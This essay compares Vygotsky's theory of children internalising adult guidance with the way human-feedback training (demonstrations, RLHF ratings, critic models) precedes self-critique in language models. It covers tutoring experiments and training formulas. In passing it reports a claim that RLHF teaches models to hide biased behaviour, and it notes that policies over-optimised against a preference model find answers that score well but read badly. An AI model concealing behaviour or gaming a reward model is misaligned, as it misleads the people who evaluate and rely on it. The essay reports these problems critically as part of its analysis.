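# Human feedback training as the external regulator before AI self-critique

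## From adult guidance to self-guidance, in children and in language models

Self-regulation means directing and correcting one's own behaviour without outside help. Children acquire it over several years. In *Genesis of Higher Mental Functions* (1931), the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that they acquire it from other people. In his account, adults first direct what a child does, largely in words, and the child later directs itself by the same means. Some companies train AI language models in a similar-looking order. People first show a model what good answers look like and judge the answers it gives. Developers then ask the model to criticise its own answers against written principles. Human feedback may play the same role as the adult's guidance, or the two processes may share only the order of events.

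### The child's sequence

A girl of two and a half is holding a jigsaw piece, with no plan for where to put it. Her mother asks, "Where does this piece go?", and the girl looks at the picture and tries a gap. A year or two later, working on a puzzle alone, she asks the same question aloud and answers it by putting the piece in. Some years after that, she asks it silently, or in a form so short that it is hardly a question.

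Vygotsky stated as a general law that every function in a child's cultural development "appears on the stage twice", first between people and then within the child. He applied this law to voluntary attention, logical memory, concept formation and the will. He drew on another law, which he credited to the French psychologist Pierre Janet, that children come to apply to themselves the forms of behaviour that others first applied to them. He compared this to work, which in its early forms has one person directing and another carrying out the task. An important step comes when a single person does both.

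A function changes as a child internalizes it, so Vygotsky's thesis does not predict that the child's inner speech will be a copy of the mother's. His example is pointing. A baby reaches for something too far away and fails to grasp it. The mother takes the reach as a sign that the baby wants the object, and the baby gradually turns the failed grasp into a smaller, simpler movement meant for her. She never demonstrates pointing, but her response gives the movement its meaning. *Mind in Society* (Vygotsky, 1978), a posthumous collection, adds that internalization takes a long series of developmental events and that many functions never complete it.

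Psychologists call the spoken middle step private speech. Winsler's *Still Talking to Ourselves after All These Years* repeats the standard definition, which is audible speech not addressed to another person. Children talk this way while working on a task, and *Private speech* (Liang, Tay and Dennis, 2026) gives the example "where does this go… here". It reports that such talk peaks in the preschool years and mostly goes quiet by about seven or eight. The silent speech that follows is called inner speech. People of any age still talk to themselves aloud more when a task is hard and less as they master it.

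Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who described this talk in 1923, thought it was failed conversation. He believed that small children talk past everyone because they cannot yet take a listener's point of view, and he expected proper conversation to replace the habit. Vygotsky thought the talk was conversation turning into thought. The link with difficulty favours Vygotsky, because a failure to address a listener should not vary with how hard a puzzle is. This is evidence about what the talk is for, but not about where the child got it.

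Vygotsky's other famous idea concerns what a child can do with help. His illustration has two ten-year-olds who both perform like eight-year-olds when they work alone. An examiner then helps them, with a demonstration, a leading question or the first step of a solution. One child now solves problems meant for twelve-year-olds, and the other gets only as far as nine. The zone of proximal development is the distance between what a child can do alone and what it can do under adult guidance or with more capable peers: four years for the first child, one for the second. Vygotsky expected children to do alone tomorrow what they could do only with help today. (Help inside this zone counts as scaffolding, in the sense that Pea, in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* (2004), traces to the 1970s, only if it follows the child's needs and comes down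 once the child can manage.)

In *The Adult-Child Dyad as a Problem-Solving System*, Wertsch, McNamee and colleagues (1980) measured how guidance shifts from mother to child. They filmed 18 mothers and their children, six pairs at each of three ages, building a toy-truck puzzle to match a finished copy. Six square pieces made up the truck's cargo, but the pile also held spare squares, so nobody could place the cargo correctly without looking at the copy. The researchers called a child's look at the copy other-regulated if the mother had just prompted it, either by pointing or by saying something like "Where's the blue one in the other puzzle?", and self-regulated if she had not.

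| Age group | Looks at the copy per cargo piece | Share of looks that the mother prompted | Share of prompted looks after which she helped again before the piece was in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2½ years | 1.91 | 76% | 96% |
| 3½ years | 1.82 | 29% | 56% |
| 4½ years | 1.71 | 13% | 33% |

The older children looked at the copy no more often than the younger ones, but they looked without being told and more often knew what to do next. Even after looking on their own, the youngest needed further help 98% of the time, which suggests that they were not yet looking at the copy as part of a plan.

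This is good evidence that adult guidance comes before self-guidance, but weaker evidence that it causes self-guidance. Each age group contained different children, so nobody observed the same child gradually taking over her mother's prompts. The key measure was also where children looked, not what they said to themselves. A child of four and a half might check the copy unprompted simply because she is older. Saxe, in *Reflections on J.V. Wertsch's 'From Social Interaction to Higher Psychological Processes'* (2008), raises the same problem about Wertsch's earlier analysis of the puzzle, asking what evidence would show that the mother's activity plays a causal role.

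Wertsch proposed a mechanism, which Saxe quotes at length. In his account, the child follows her mother's directions before she sees the task as her mother does, and comes to see it that way by working out how the words, her own actions and the situation fit together.

### The model's sequence

Developers start a language model with pretraining, in which they train a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably do what a user asks.

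In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample requests, and developers train the model further to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and pick the better one, and developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict those picks. They then train the policy, the model that writes the answers, to get high scores from the preference model.

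A critic model writes criticisms of answers, its own or another model's. Developers can train one on criticisms that people have written.

In principle-based self-critique, a model receives its own answer and a written principle, identifies where the answer falls short, and rewrites it. Developers call the list of principles a constitution, after Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Not every model goes through all of these stages, and critic models can come at different points in the order.

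This section examines the claim that the human-feedback stages play the same role in the development of self-critique as the adult plays in the development of private speech. In this comparison, the people who write, rank or criticise answers correspond to the mother. They are the external regulator, a person or system that directs and corrects a learner's behaviour before the learner can do so itself. The model's written criticism of its own draft corresponds to the question that the girl asks aloud.

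Children start talking to themselves without being asked, whereas a model in this procedure criticises its answer because a developer has instructed it to. Winsler reports that Western readers of Vygotsky were quick to equate spontaneous private speech with verbal strategies that an adult trains a child to use, and that researchers now treat them as different kinds of speech. Principle-based self-critique looks more like the trained strategy. This doesn't refute the claim, since the content of a prompted criticism could still come from earlier human feedback, but it makes private speech a looser match than it first appears.

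### Four readings of "precedes"

Human feedback precedes self-critique in the models that have had both, but "precedes" can mean at least four things. Suppose an eight-year-old girl called Nadia gets into the habit of checking her sums. Four things that happened earlier illustrate the different meanings.

- Her family moved house in August. The move was merely *earlier in time*.
- She got glasses in September and could read the blackboard at last. The glasses were an *enabling condition*: they made the habit easier to acquire, though a seat in the front row might have served.
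- She had learned to read numbers. That was a *necessary condition*, because nobody can check a written sum without it.
- Her teacher kept asking, "Is that about as big as you expected?", and this is now what Nadia asks herself. The teacher's question was a *formative source*, an earlier stage whose content the learner takes over and later applies to herself.

A calendar of Nadia's year would not show how the house move differs from the teacher's question. Either of the last two conditions can also hold without the other. The teacher was not necessary, because an older brother could have asked the same question, but the words in Nadia's head are the teacher's. Nadia had to be able to read numbers, but that skill contributed nothing to the wording.

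Vygotsky's distinctive claim is Janet's law, that what children do to themselves is what others did to them, even if in altered form. The law describes the source of higher mental functions. Vygotsky also wrote that every such function "necessarily passes through an external stage", but a necessary condition need not be a source. For example, a child needs sleep and food to think, but thinking is not an internalized form of either.

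Research on inner speech shows how the necessary reading can fail while the rest of the theory stands. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), in *Inner Speech*, discuss the objection that the ability to hold speech sounds in mind develops before private speech does, possibly as early as 18 months. They accept that this rules out a stage of private speech as a necessary condition for verbal thought. In their view it leaves the Vygotskian account intact, because that account is about how children come to use language to govern themselves, and not about the memory system that makes such use possible. (The dispute is over the step from private speech to silent thought, one step later than the adult's contribution, but the logic carries over.)

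If a language model could criticise itself competently without human feedback, feedback would not be necessary, but it might still have shaped the self-criticism of every model that did receive it. If self-critique failed without feedback, the reason might be only that a base model doesn't follow the instruction to criticise. Feedback could fix that without supplying any of the standards used in the criticism.

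Developers can also run experiments that no psychologist could run on a child. They can train the same base model twice, leaving out a stage the second time, to test whether that stage is necessary for self-critique. To test whether the stage shapes the model's standards, they would keep it and change its content. For example, raters could reward short answers in one run and cautious answers in the other. If the first model later criticized its own drafts for wordiness and the second for recklessness, under identical instructions, those standards would have come from the raters. Without such a comparison, the standards could also have come from the pretraining text, which is full of people correcting one another in book reviews, edited drafts and online quarrels.

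### Vygotsky in earlier AI research

Researchers had applied Vygotsky's ideas to AI before the comparison with feedback training came up. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022), in *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, discuss "autotelic" agents, programs that set their own goals and learn by acting in a physical or simulated world. They propose that these agents should learn the language of the people around them and make it a tool for their own use. An agent would first learn from descriptions, instructions and explanations that others give it, then learn to produce them for itself so that it could continue without a partner.

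Colas and colleagues' best example is a system called IMAGINE, which invents new goals by recombining descriptions of goals it has met before. Its social partner's descriptions are mostly about objects and their attributes, so the invented goals are too. The partner is a formative source in the strict sense, because its habits of description reappear in the agent's goals. This is by design, since the builders made those goals out of the partner's sentences. A preference model gives the policy a score, which is a less direct influence. Self-correction was still mostly a hope in 2022. Colas and colleagues found only a few systems that produced language to guide themselves, and they listed corrections and advice among the kinds of feedback that future agents should learn to give themselves.

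Musat, Tolins and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, deal more directly with language models as people now use them. They argue that good private reasoning is internalised conversation, and that a model learns to propose, challenge and repair ideas internally by doing so with others. They also hold that an agent learns more from its own account of events than from raw observations, and that the quality of the conversations it has mastered limits the quality of its reasoning. On this view, a model whose partners always agreed with it would develop a useless inner critic. They add that assigning a model the role of critic is not enough to make it a good one.

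Musat and colleagues wrote a position paper, and its decisive tests are still proposals. In one, researchers would train some agents on solitary reasoning and others on records of several agents resolving a dispute. If the solitary reasoners did equally well on unfamiliar problems, Musat and colleagues would consider their hypothesis rejected. They also acknowledge a serious rival explanation, that self-questioning helps because the model does more computation before it answers, whatever form the extra text takes.

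They mention human feedback training only in passing, and critically. They write that RLHF often works as "repression", hiding biased behaviour until a user finds a prompt that brings it back. If so, the human-feedback stages would be a poor stand-in for Vygotsky's adult, because the model would have learned what to hide rather than how to judge. But their only citation for this is an essay that applies Jungian psychology to AI, so the remark should not carry much weight.

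In *LLMs and the ZPD*, Wallis (2026) argues that text completion amounts to what Vygotsky's circle called primitive thinking, which works by continuing familiar practices, and that thinking with symbols has to be taught through interaction. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an older OpenAI model, could play decent chess, but in his reading it was continuing the record of a game without representing the pieces. This gives the base model a place in Vygotsky's scheme, but Wallis does not ask whether ratings or demonstrations are the kind of interaction that teaches symbolic thinking.

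Liang and colleagues tested GPT-4o for private speech by telling it that it was a three- or four-year-old alone in a room with blocks. They collected 509 utterances and sorted them into ten categories that psychologists use for children's self-talk. The mix of categories correlated at 0.93 with that of Turkish children in free play, but at only 0.01 with that of children in an older study, who had a set task and some adult help. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference in task. The experiment shows that a model asked to play a child can produce self-talk with a mix of categories like a child's. But GPT-4o had already been through human feedback training, and without a base model for comparison, we can't tell whether the self-talk came from the human feedback or from the many pages about small children in its training text.

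## What an adult must do to count as scaffolding a child

Whether human feedback counts as scaffolding depends on how the word is defined, and much ordinary help doesn't qualify. A father who ties his daughter's shoelaces every morning is helping her, but he isn't scaffolding. Psychologists who study tutoring use the word more narrowly, and some define it so exactly that an observer can mark each piece of help in a recorded lesson as following or breaking the rules.

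### The block pyramid

The psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the term "scaffolding" in 1976, after studying how a tutor taught 30 children, aged three to five, to build a pyramid from 21 wooden blocks. *The Metaphor of Scaffolding* (Stone, 1998) quotes their definition: help that lets a child reach a goal "which would be beyond his unassisted efforts". Stone stresses that, for them, the help also had to improve the child's understanding of the task, so that the child would need less help the next time.

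The pyramid has five square layers of four blocks each, with a single block on top. To make a layer, a child joins two blocks so that two half-pegs meet, joins the other two so that two half-holes meet, and pushes the pairs together. The same steps work for layers of every size, so the child can learn a general method while building the pyramid. The child can also make many mistakes, because any peg fits any hole and any layer will sit on any other. Wood (1986), in *Aspects of teaching and learning*, reports that four-year-olds cannot build the pyramid without teaching, but can do most or all of it alone after good teaching.

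Wood, Bruner and Ross gave the tutor six jobs: getting the child interested, reducing the number of choices, keeping the child working towards the goal, marking the features that matter, controlling frustration, and demonstrating a good solution. Some of these jobs can take little effort. Mothers who taught the task would rest a hand over a block so it didn't distract the child, and a tutor might hold a finished pair while the child worked on the second pair.

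A printed instruction leaflet can do several of these jobs, such as showing the solution, marking the important features and breaking the work into steps. But every child gets the same leaflet, and its writer never sees where a particular child is stuck. A tutor does see this, and Pea treats such diagnosis as part of what scaffolding means. The tutor keeps checking the help against what the child can do, and adjusts it. Wood (2021), in *The Why?*, a lecture given in 2002, describes each piece of help as a hypothesis about how much the learner needs, tested by the child's next move.

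Wood, Bruner and Ross thought a child must be able to recognise a correct result before scaffolding can work, because a child with no idea of the goal cannot tell what a correction is meant to fix. Three-year-olds who had seen a finished layer could recognise a correct one before they could build it. They usually took their own attempt apart if it looked different, and almost never did if it looked right.

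### A rule for giving more or less help

Wood and his colleagues sorted everything a tutor might do in this task into five levels, by how much control the tutor takes over the next step.

| Level | Kind of help | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General prompt | "Now you make something" |
| 2 | Specific instruction in words | "Get four big blocks" |
| 3 | Pointing out the material | The tutor points to the block that the child needs |
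| 4 | Preparing the next step | The tutor turns two blocks so that the hole faces the peg |
| 5 | Demonstration | The tutor joins the blocks while the child watches |

Under the contingent shift rule, if the child fails after a given level of help, the tutor immediately gives more. If the child succeeds, any further help must be less than the help that came before the success. In the experimental version, the tutor moves one level at a time, from level *L* to *L* + 1 if the child fails and to *L* − 1 if the child succeeds. Level 5 is the highest, and a child who succeeds after a level 1 prompt may need no more help.

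Suppose a three-year-old called Sam is starting on the bottom layer. The tutor begins at level 2 with "Get four big blocks." Sam collects three big ones and a small one, so she moves up to level 3 and points to the big block he missed. He fetches it, so she drops back to level 2 and asks, "Can you find two that fit together?" Sam pushes a peg into a hole, but he has twisted the blocks and the half-pegs are on opposite sides. She returns to level 3, points at the half-pegs and says that they should touch. Sam turns the wrong block, so she moves up to level 4, lines the two blocks up and leaves him only to push them together. He does, so she goes down to level 3 for the second pair and points to the blocks he has left.

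The tutor could not have written this sequence down beforehand. She pointed twice in the first five turns, then gave less help where Sam had managed the step and more where Sam had not. A thought experiment from Wood makes a good test of contingency. If a perfectly contingent tutor taught one quick pupil and one struggling pupil, someone who watched only the tutor should be able to tell which pupil was which.

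Real tutors fall short of this. A trained experimenter who was trying to follow the rule managed it only about 85% of the time. She had to watch the child, remember what she had said last and answer quickly at the right level. According to Wood, untrained tutors often repeat what they have just said and add detail, which makes the message harder to follow. The rule also leaves some cases open. If a child ignores the suggestion and does something else that is useful, it isn't obvious whether the tutor should count a failure or change her own goal. (Wood would follow the child, unless the skipped step has to come first.)

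Wood, Wood and Middleton tested the rule in 1978 with 32 three-year-olds, in four groups of eight. One group received contingent teaching, one only demonstrations, and one only spoken instructions. In the fourth, the tutor switched between the most and the least explicit help from one block to the next, whatever the child had just done. When the children then tried the pyramid alone, the contingent group did significantly better than the others.

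The most useful comparison is with the swinging tutor, who gave children plenty of help but varied it without regard to how they were doing. Their poorer results suggest that adjusting help to performance matters, not just the amount or variety of help. But Stone points out that nobody tested the children before the lesson. With eight children in each group, the contingent group could have started out ahead.

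Later experiments addressed parts of this problem. Stone describes one by Pacifici and Bearison, who tested 29 three-year-olds on puzzles before and after a lesson. Nine had the lesson with their mothers, and 20 had it with an experimenter who followed a graded series of prompts. Both groups improved, but the experimenter's group improved more. Her help was contingent more often than the mothers', although a stranger with a script also differs from a mother in other ways. Day and Cordon taught a balance-scale problem to 64 third-graders, half of them contingently. The children taught contingently learned faster and remembered better, even after controlling for verbal intelligence, impulsivity and independence.

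### Contingency, fading and transfer of responsibility

Van de Pol, Volman and Beishuizen (2010), in *Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction*, reviewed a decade of research and identified three key characteristics of scaffolding. *Contingency* is the adjustment of help to what the learner can do at that moment, with more after failure and less after success. *Fading* is the gradual withdrawal of help as the learner becomes able to work alone. *Transfer of responsibility* is the learner's taking over of the control that the helper used to exercise. They found only a small number of studies of whether scaffolding works. Those studies suggested that it does, but measuring it remained the field's main difficulty. (In 2015 van de Pol and colleagues found that contingent help is not better under all conditions, and meta-analysts disagree about how much fading adds.)

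Good tutoring usually combines contingency, fading and transfer of responsibility, but each can occur without the others. A chess coach who sets harder problems every week may adjust her hints perfectly and still give as many in June as in January, which is contingency without fading. A school that takes down its multiplication posters at Easter fades its help without checking who still needs it. Parents who stop reminding their son about his homework have faded their help completely, but if he then stops doing it, he has not taken over any responsibility.

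Wood divides contingency into three decisions: how much help to give, what to work on next, and when to step in. He recommends choosing tasks on which the learner mostly succeeds, because a learner who faces too many uncertainties at once can't tell which of them the feedback is about. At home, children often choose what to work on themselves. Wood cites recordings by Wells in which three-year-olds started 70% of their exchanges with their parents, so the adult was usually helping with something the child already wanted to do.

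Deciding when to step in is the hardest part to automate, as Wood and Wood (1999), in *Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring*, found when they built a computer program to teach algebra. The program applied the shift rule to its hints. After a level 3 hint, a correct step brought the next hint down to level 2, and a further request for help brought it up to level 4. But the program couldn't tell whether a pupil was stuck or thinking, so Wood and Wood left it to the pupils to ask. In a trial with 42 pupils aged 14 and 15, those who knew little algebra at the start learned more if they tended to ask for help rather than risk an error. This correlation doesn't show that the shift rule was responsible. The program does show that a machine can be the helper, as long as it has some signal of how the learner is doing.

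Pea's main requirement is that the help fades. If help makes a task possible and is never withdrawn, he calls the result "distributed intelligence", because the ability belongs to the person and the tool together. He takes his example from Sherin, Reiser and Edelson, who doubted that a calculator should be called a scaffold once it is a fixed part of doing mathematics. A pupil who divides with a calculator gets the same help with her thousandth division as with her first, and she may be no closer to doing one on paper.

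Pea asks why anyone should withdraw a tool, such as a calculator, that will always be at hand, and he suspects that the insistence on fading is a little puritanical. But he worries about what we conclude about the learner. If a pupil does well with the tool, we know what she can do with it, and we need to take it away to find out what she can do alone. Pea compares the risk of misjudging her to the case of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up subtle cues from its owner. By the same reasoning, a language model that criticises itself well only when a developer supplies a written principle is more like the pupil with the calculator than the child who no longer needs her tutor.

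### Does an adult's guidance produce self-regulation?

The tutoring experiments show that contingent help teaches children the task they are working on. Vygotsky's claim about self-regulation is broader, because a child could master the pyramid without getting better at directing her own behaviour elsewhere. To support it, researchers must link adult help to what children say to themselves, or to their self-control in general.

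Goudena (1987), in *The Social Nature of Private Speech of Preschoolers During Problem Solving*, tested whether four-year-olds use more private speech after collaborating with an adult. The 22 children first spent time with an adult who either collaborated with them or did not. They then worked on a problem while the adult stayed nearby without taking part. As Goudena had predicted, the children talked to themselves more when the adult had collaborated with them.

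Because Goudena varied the adult's behaviour, the experiment is better evidence that collaboration leads children to talk to themselves more than a correlation would be. But the children may not have absorbed any guidance. In Goudena's view, private speech is partly an indirect appeal for help, and a child has more reason to appeal to an adult who has just been helpful. Goudena also found no reliable relationship between how much the children talked to themselves and how well they did the task.

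Winsler, Diaz and Montero looked for that second connection in 1997. According to Fernyhough and Fradley's summary in *Private Speech on an Executive Task*, children's task-relevant talk predicted immediate improvement on an attention task when the child had been able to benefit from an adult's scaffolding. That is closer to what Vygotsky would expect. However, Winsler and his co-authors scored each attempt only as a pass or a fail, and they counted everything a child said while working alone as private speech. They also did not assign children to talk or keep quiet, so the children who talked usefully may have been more capable to begin with.

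Fernyhough and Fradley studied 46 children aged five and six, who moved coloured balls between pegs to match a pattern in two sessions a week apart. Self-regulatory talk was related to performance in the same session but not to performance a week later. Several earlier studies had instead found that private speech predicted later success better than immediate success. The findings may differ because the tasks varied in difficulty, and children talk to themselves most when a task is moderately difficult.

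In *Microgenetic Change in the Quantity and Quality of Preschoolers’ Private Speech*, Duncan and Pratt (1997) observed 40 five-year-olds three times over a few days. On paper-folding tasks, a growing share of the children's private speech came before an action rather than during or after it, a shift from commentary to planning that Vygotsky had described. But all the children had the same kind of practice with the experimenter, so the study can't show whether an adult's help changes private speech.

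Longitudinal studies measure executive function, which is broader than performance on one task and covers planning, holding information in mind and overriding automatic responses. Zebdi, Goyet and colleagues (2016) review two of these studies in *Psychological Disorders and Ecological Factors Affect the Development of Executive Functions*. Hughes and Ensor found that mothers' scaffolding predicted the development of executive function between ages two and four better than imitation or general measures of good or bad parenting did. Bernier and colleagues followed 80 mothers and their children. They found that scaffolding early in the child's second year predicted working memory at 18 months and, at 26 months, performance on tasks that set one response against another. These links held after allowing for the mother's education and general cognitive ability.

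Bernier and colleagues measured scaffolding as "autonomy support". *Autonomy Support in Toddlerhood* (Hughes, Lindberg and Devine, 2018) describes the two as closely overlapping. Observers rate a parent highly for fitting help to the child, using hints and encouragement, following the child's pace and leaving the child some choices. This rating is close to a measure of contingency, but it is a general impression of a few minutes' play rather than a count of how often the parent increases or reduces help after the child succeeds or fails.

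These findings are correlations, so a mother's behaviour could predict her child's self-control without causing it. For example, a mother with good self-control may find it easier to hold back while her son struggles with a puzzle, and he may inherit some of that self-control. Controlling for her education removes only part of this problem. Wang and Gai (2024), in *Bidirectional Relationship between Positive Parenting Behavior and Children's Self-Regulation*, cite genetic research that attributes most of the differences between children in a closely related form of self-control to their environment. This weakens the genetic objection, but a child's environment includes siblings, nursery and luck as well as the mother's behaviour.

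Children may also shape how their parents behave, since it is easier to be patient and offer choices to a child who can already sit still. Wang and Gai tested three-year-olds in a Chinese city three times in a year and asked their parents about warmth, structure and support for autonomy. In the first six months, better parenting predicted gains in children's ability to hold back a response (a standardised effect of 0.21), and this ability predicted gains in parenting about equally (0.25). Neither effect appeared in the following six months. For structure alone, the child's self-control predicted the parent's behaviour, but not the reverse. The sample shrank from 320 children to 84 by the end, and the parents rated themselves, so the exact sizes don't mean much. But influence in both directions is plausible, and it would inflate any estimate that attributed the whole correlation to the parent.

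By contrast, Hughes and colleagues filmed 195 toddlers doing puzzles with each parent and found that the parents' autonomy support was unrelated to the child's temperament. However, they relied on mothers' reports of temperament and had to drop one of the three scales as unreliable.

The tutoring experiments avoid both problems because a researcher decides how an unrelated tutor will teach. If the groups start out equal, neither shared genes nor an easy child can explain why one style works better. But those experiments measured success on puzzles and balance scales soon after the lesson. No study in this group assigned children to months of contingent or non-contingent help and then measured their general self-control. So there is reasonable experimental evidence that contingent help teaches a task, but only suggestive evidence that it builds self-regulation.

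Contingent help may also not be necessary. Critics told Wood that children rarely meet it in daily life, and he agreed. He called it an ideal that matters most when learning is hard, and remarked that a species able to learn only from near-perfect tutors would be badly designed. In his own studies, some children made great progress with teaching that was far from contingent. If most children learn to regulate themselves and few have highly contingent tutors, such tutoring may help self-regulation develop but can't be required for it.

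### Help looks different in different places

The five levels come from laboratory work with English-speaking families, so a checklist based on them could include customs of those families that aren't essential to scaffolding. Stone describes Greenfield's study of mothers in rural southern Mexico who were teaching their daughters to weave. With beginners, the mothers combined words with showing and guiding. As the girls gained experience, the mothers relied more on words alone, and within each session their commands gave way to indirect remarks. Although the craft and setting were very different from the block-pyramid task, these mothers also adjusted their help and gradually withdrew it.

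The tone of the help varies more. Vreden, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Helping Infants to Help*, asked 273 mothers in rural Uganda, urban Uganda and the United Kingdom to get their 16-month-olds to put three objects in a box. The Ugandan mothers were more assertive, making serious and insistent requests, while the British mothers did more reasoning and pleading. Across individual families, assertive mothers had infants who helped more, both on request and unprompted. The group comparison was more mixed, with more unprompted helping in Uganda and more helping on request in Britain. The study shows that gentle questions and explanations are only one way for an adult to guide a child. It doesn't show which style builds self-regulation, because it is about getting infants to help others. Whether a training method counts as scaffolding shouldn't depend on whether its wording is blunt or encouraging.

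### A checklist for training methods

A training method scaffolds a model, in the sense that these psychologists give the word, if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

- Does the helper find out what this learner can do now, and can the learner already recognise the goal well enough to use the help?
- Does the help increase after the learner's failures and decrease after its successes, so that someone who saw only the help could tell how the learner was doing?
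- Does the amount of help fall over time because the learner is improving?
- Once the help has gone, does the learner do the checking and correcting that the helper used to do?

A method could meet all four criteria without being necessary for the model's self-criticism or helping to form it. To test for either role, developers would have to leave out the training stage or change its content. They could also copy the swinging tutor by giving one model help that does not depend on how well it is doing.

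## What demonstrations, ratings and written critiques each teach a model

A parent helping a child with a jigsaw can show the finished picture, nod or frown at each piece, or explain why a piece doesn't fit. Demonstrations, ratings and written critiques are rough counterparts to these in model training. They differ in how much of the helper's thinking gets into the training data, which matters because a model can adopt a standard from people only if some trace of it reaches the model.

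### Demonstrations

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a request $x$ and a human answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, supervised fine-tuning minimises the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives the next token of the human's answer, given the request and the answer so far. If the answer is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 after "is", that token adds 0.69 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the token adds only 0.11. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that this is the pretraining loss, except that developers leave the request's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write answers and not questions.

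OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is an early example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote answers for a training set of about 13,000 requests. The contractors had to work out what each user wanted, and skipped requests that were too unclear.

A contractor might write an opening sentence, notice that it doesn't answer the question, delete it and start again. The model gets only the final text, so the training data leaves out the noticing and deleting that a model would have to do to criticise its own draft. The demonstrations in Wood's block task showed the child more of the process, because the child watched the tutor join the blocks. A written answer can include its working, as a worked solution in algebra does, but it usually leaves out the writer's abandoned attempts.

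The formula also gives every token the same weight, so a word that expresses the contractor's uncertainty counts no more than a comma. During training, the model always continues from the human's words, so it gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes.

The text in the formula doesn't have to be an answer, though. If people write criticisms of answers, developers can use the same loss to train a model to write criticisms. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore train a model on a person's reasons, as long as the person writes them down.

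The helper is also less often a person than in 2022. Lambert describes Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe from 2024 whose first stage uses about a million examples, most written by other models. Those models were themselves taught by people, so a model trained on their examples may still learn human standards indirectly.

### Ratings

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps, and the model writes two answers. Answer A is short and warns against leaving rice out overnight. Answer B is twice as long and has no warning. Two raters, Ana and Ben, both choose A, Ana because of the warning and Ben because it is short. Their choices leave identical records.

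Developers use such records to train the preference model, which gives each answer a score $r$. The usual formula comes from Bradley and Terry's statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the preference model assigned to the rater's choice. It is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so training changes the scores more when the rater makes the less probable choice.

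For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per request, and the training set covered 33,000 requests. Ouyang and colleagues then trained the policy with reinforcement learning to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The first term is the preference model's score for the policy's answer. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For example, if the policy has become 20 times as likely to write answer A as the earlier model was, the logarithm is about 3. With $\beta$ set to 0.1, the penalty is 0.3, and A's score of 2 shrinks to 1.7. Developers need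 the penalty because the preference model is only an approximation of the raters, and a policy that chases its scores too hard finds answers that score well and read badly. (The main version of InstructGPT had a further term, which kept the policy good at predicting ordinary text.)

No person judged answers during this last stage. The 31,000 requests had no human labels, and the preference model supplied every score.

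Raters preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, the base model it came from, 85% of the time. They still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of good answers. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

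When contractors evaluated models, they also recorded, among other things, whether an answer invented facts or ignored an instruction. But the preference model's loss uses only which answer won, so the model is not trained on the raters' reasons. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, observe that people often spend several minutes on a comparison that yields a single bit of information. Even a full ranking of nine answers carries at most about 18 bits, less than most written sentences.

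More detail disappears between the preference model and the policy. As Lambert explains, RLHF rewards the whole response. If answer A scores 2, the warning, the brevity and the opening word all share the credit. Similarly, a mother who said only "2" when her daughter finished a puzzle wouldn't be telling her which moves had helped.

Still, a model can learn a standard from ratings without the reasons for each choice. If thousands of raters prefer answers with safety warnings, the preference model will learn to score warnings highly, and the policy will learn to include them. But if answers with warnings are usually also longer, the comparisons may not show which feature the raters wanted, and Lambert lists a bias towards length among the known problems of RLHF. Raters also disagree. InstructGPT's contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, so the preference model was learning something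 like an average taste, which may not match any one person's reasons.

### Critics that help human raters

Saunders and colleagues trained models to describe in words what was wrong with a summary. Contractors wrote questions about short texts, such as "Summarize the story's setting", along with example summaries, then criticised summaries that a model had written. One summary described a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train a single model on several tasks together, including writing summaries, saying whether a summary had a flaw, criticising it, judging whether a criticism was helpful, and revising the summary.

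They then asked people to find as many flaws as they could in a summary, with or without eight criticisms from the model. People with the criticisms found about 50% more flaws. For the hardest test, contractors had written summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw, which people found 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The help did not make people much more likely to accept invalid criticisms, since the contractors who had hidden the flaws judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones.

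A large model could also use its own criticisms to revise summaries. These revisions were better than ones made without a criticism, but only if the model first picked the best of several criticisms. Small models gained almost nothing from revising.

Saunders and colleagues also measured a gap between detecting a flaw and stating it. The model wrote two summaries for the same question, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. One used the model's own estimate of the probability that each summary had a flaw. In the other, the model wrote a criticism of each summary, and people judged whether the criticism was valid and how serious the flaw was. Choosing by the model's estimate gave better summaries, and larger models did not close the gap. The same thing happened with logic puzzles, but the written criticisms were the better guide for addition and reading-comprehension questions.

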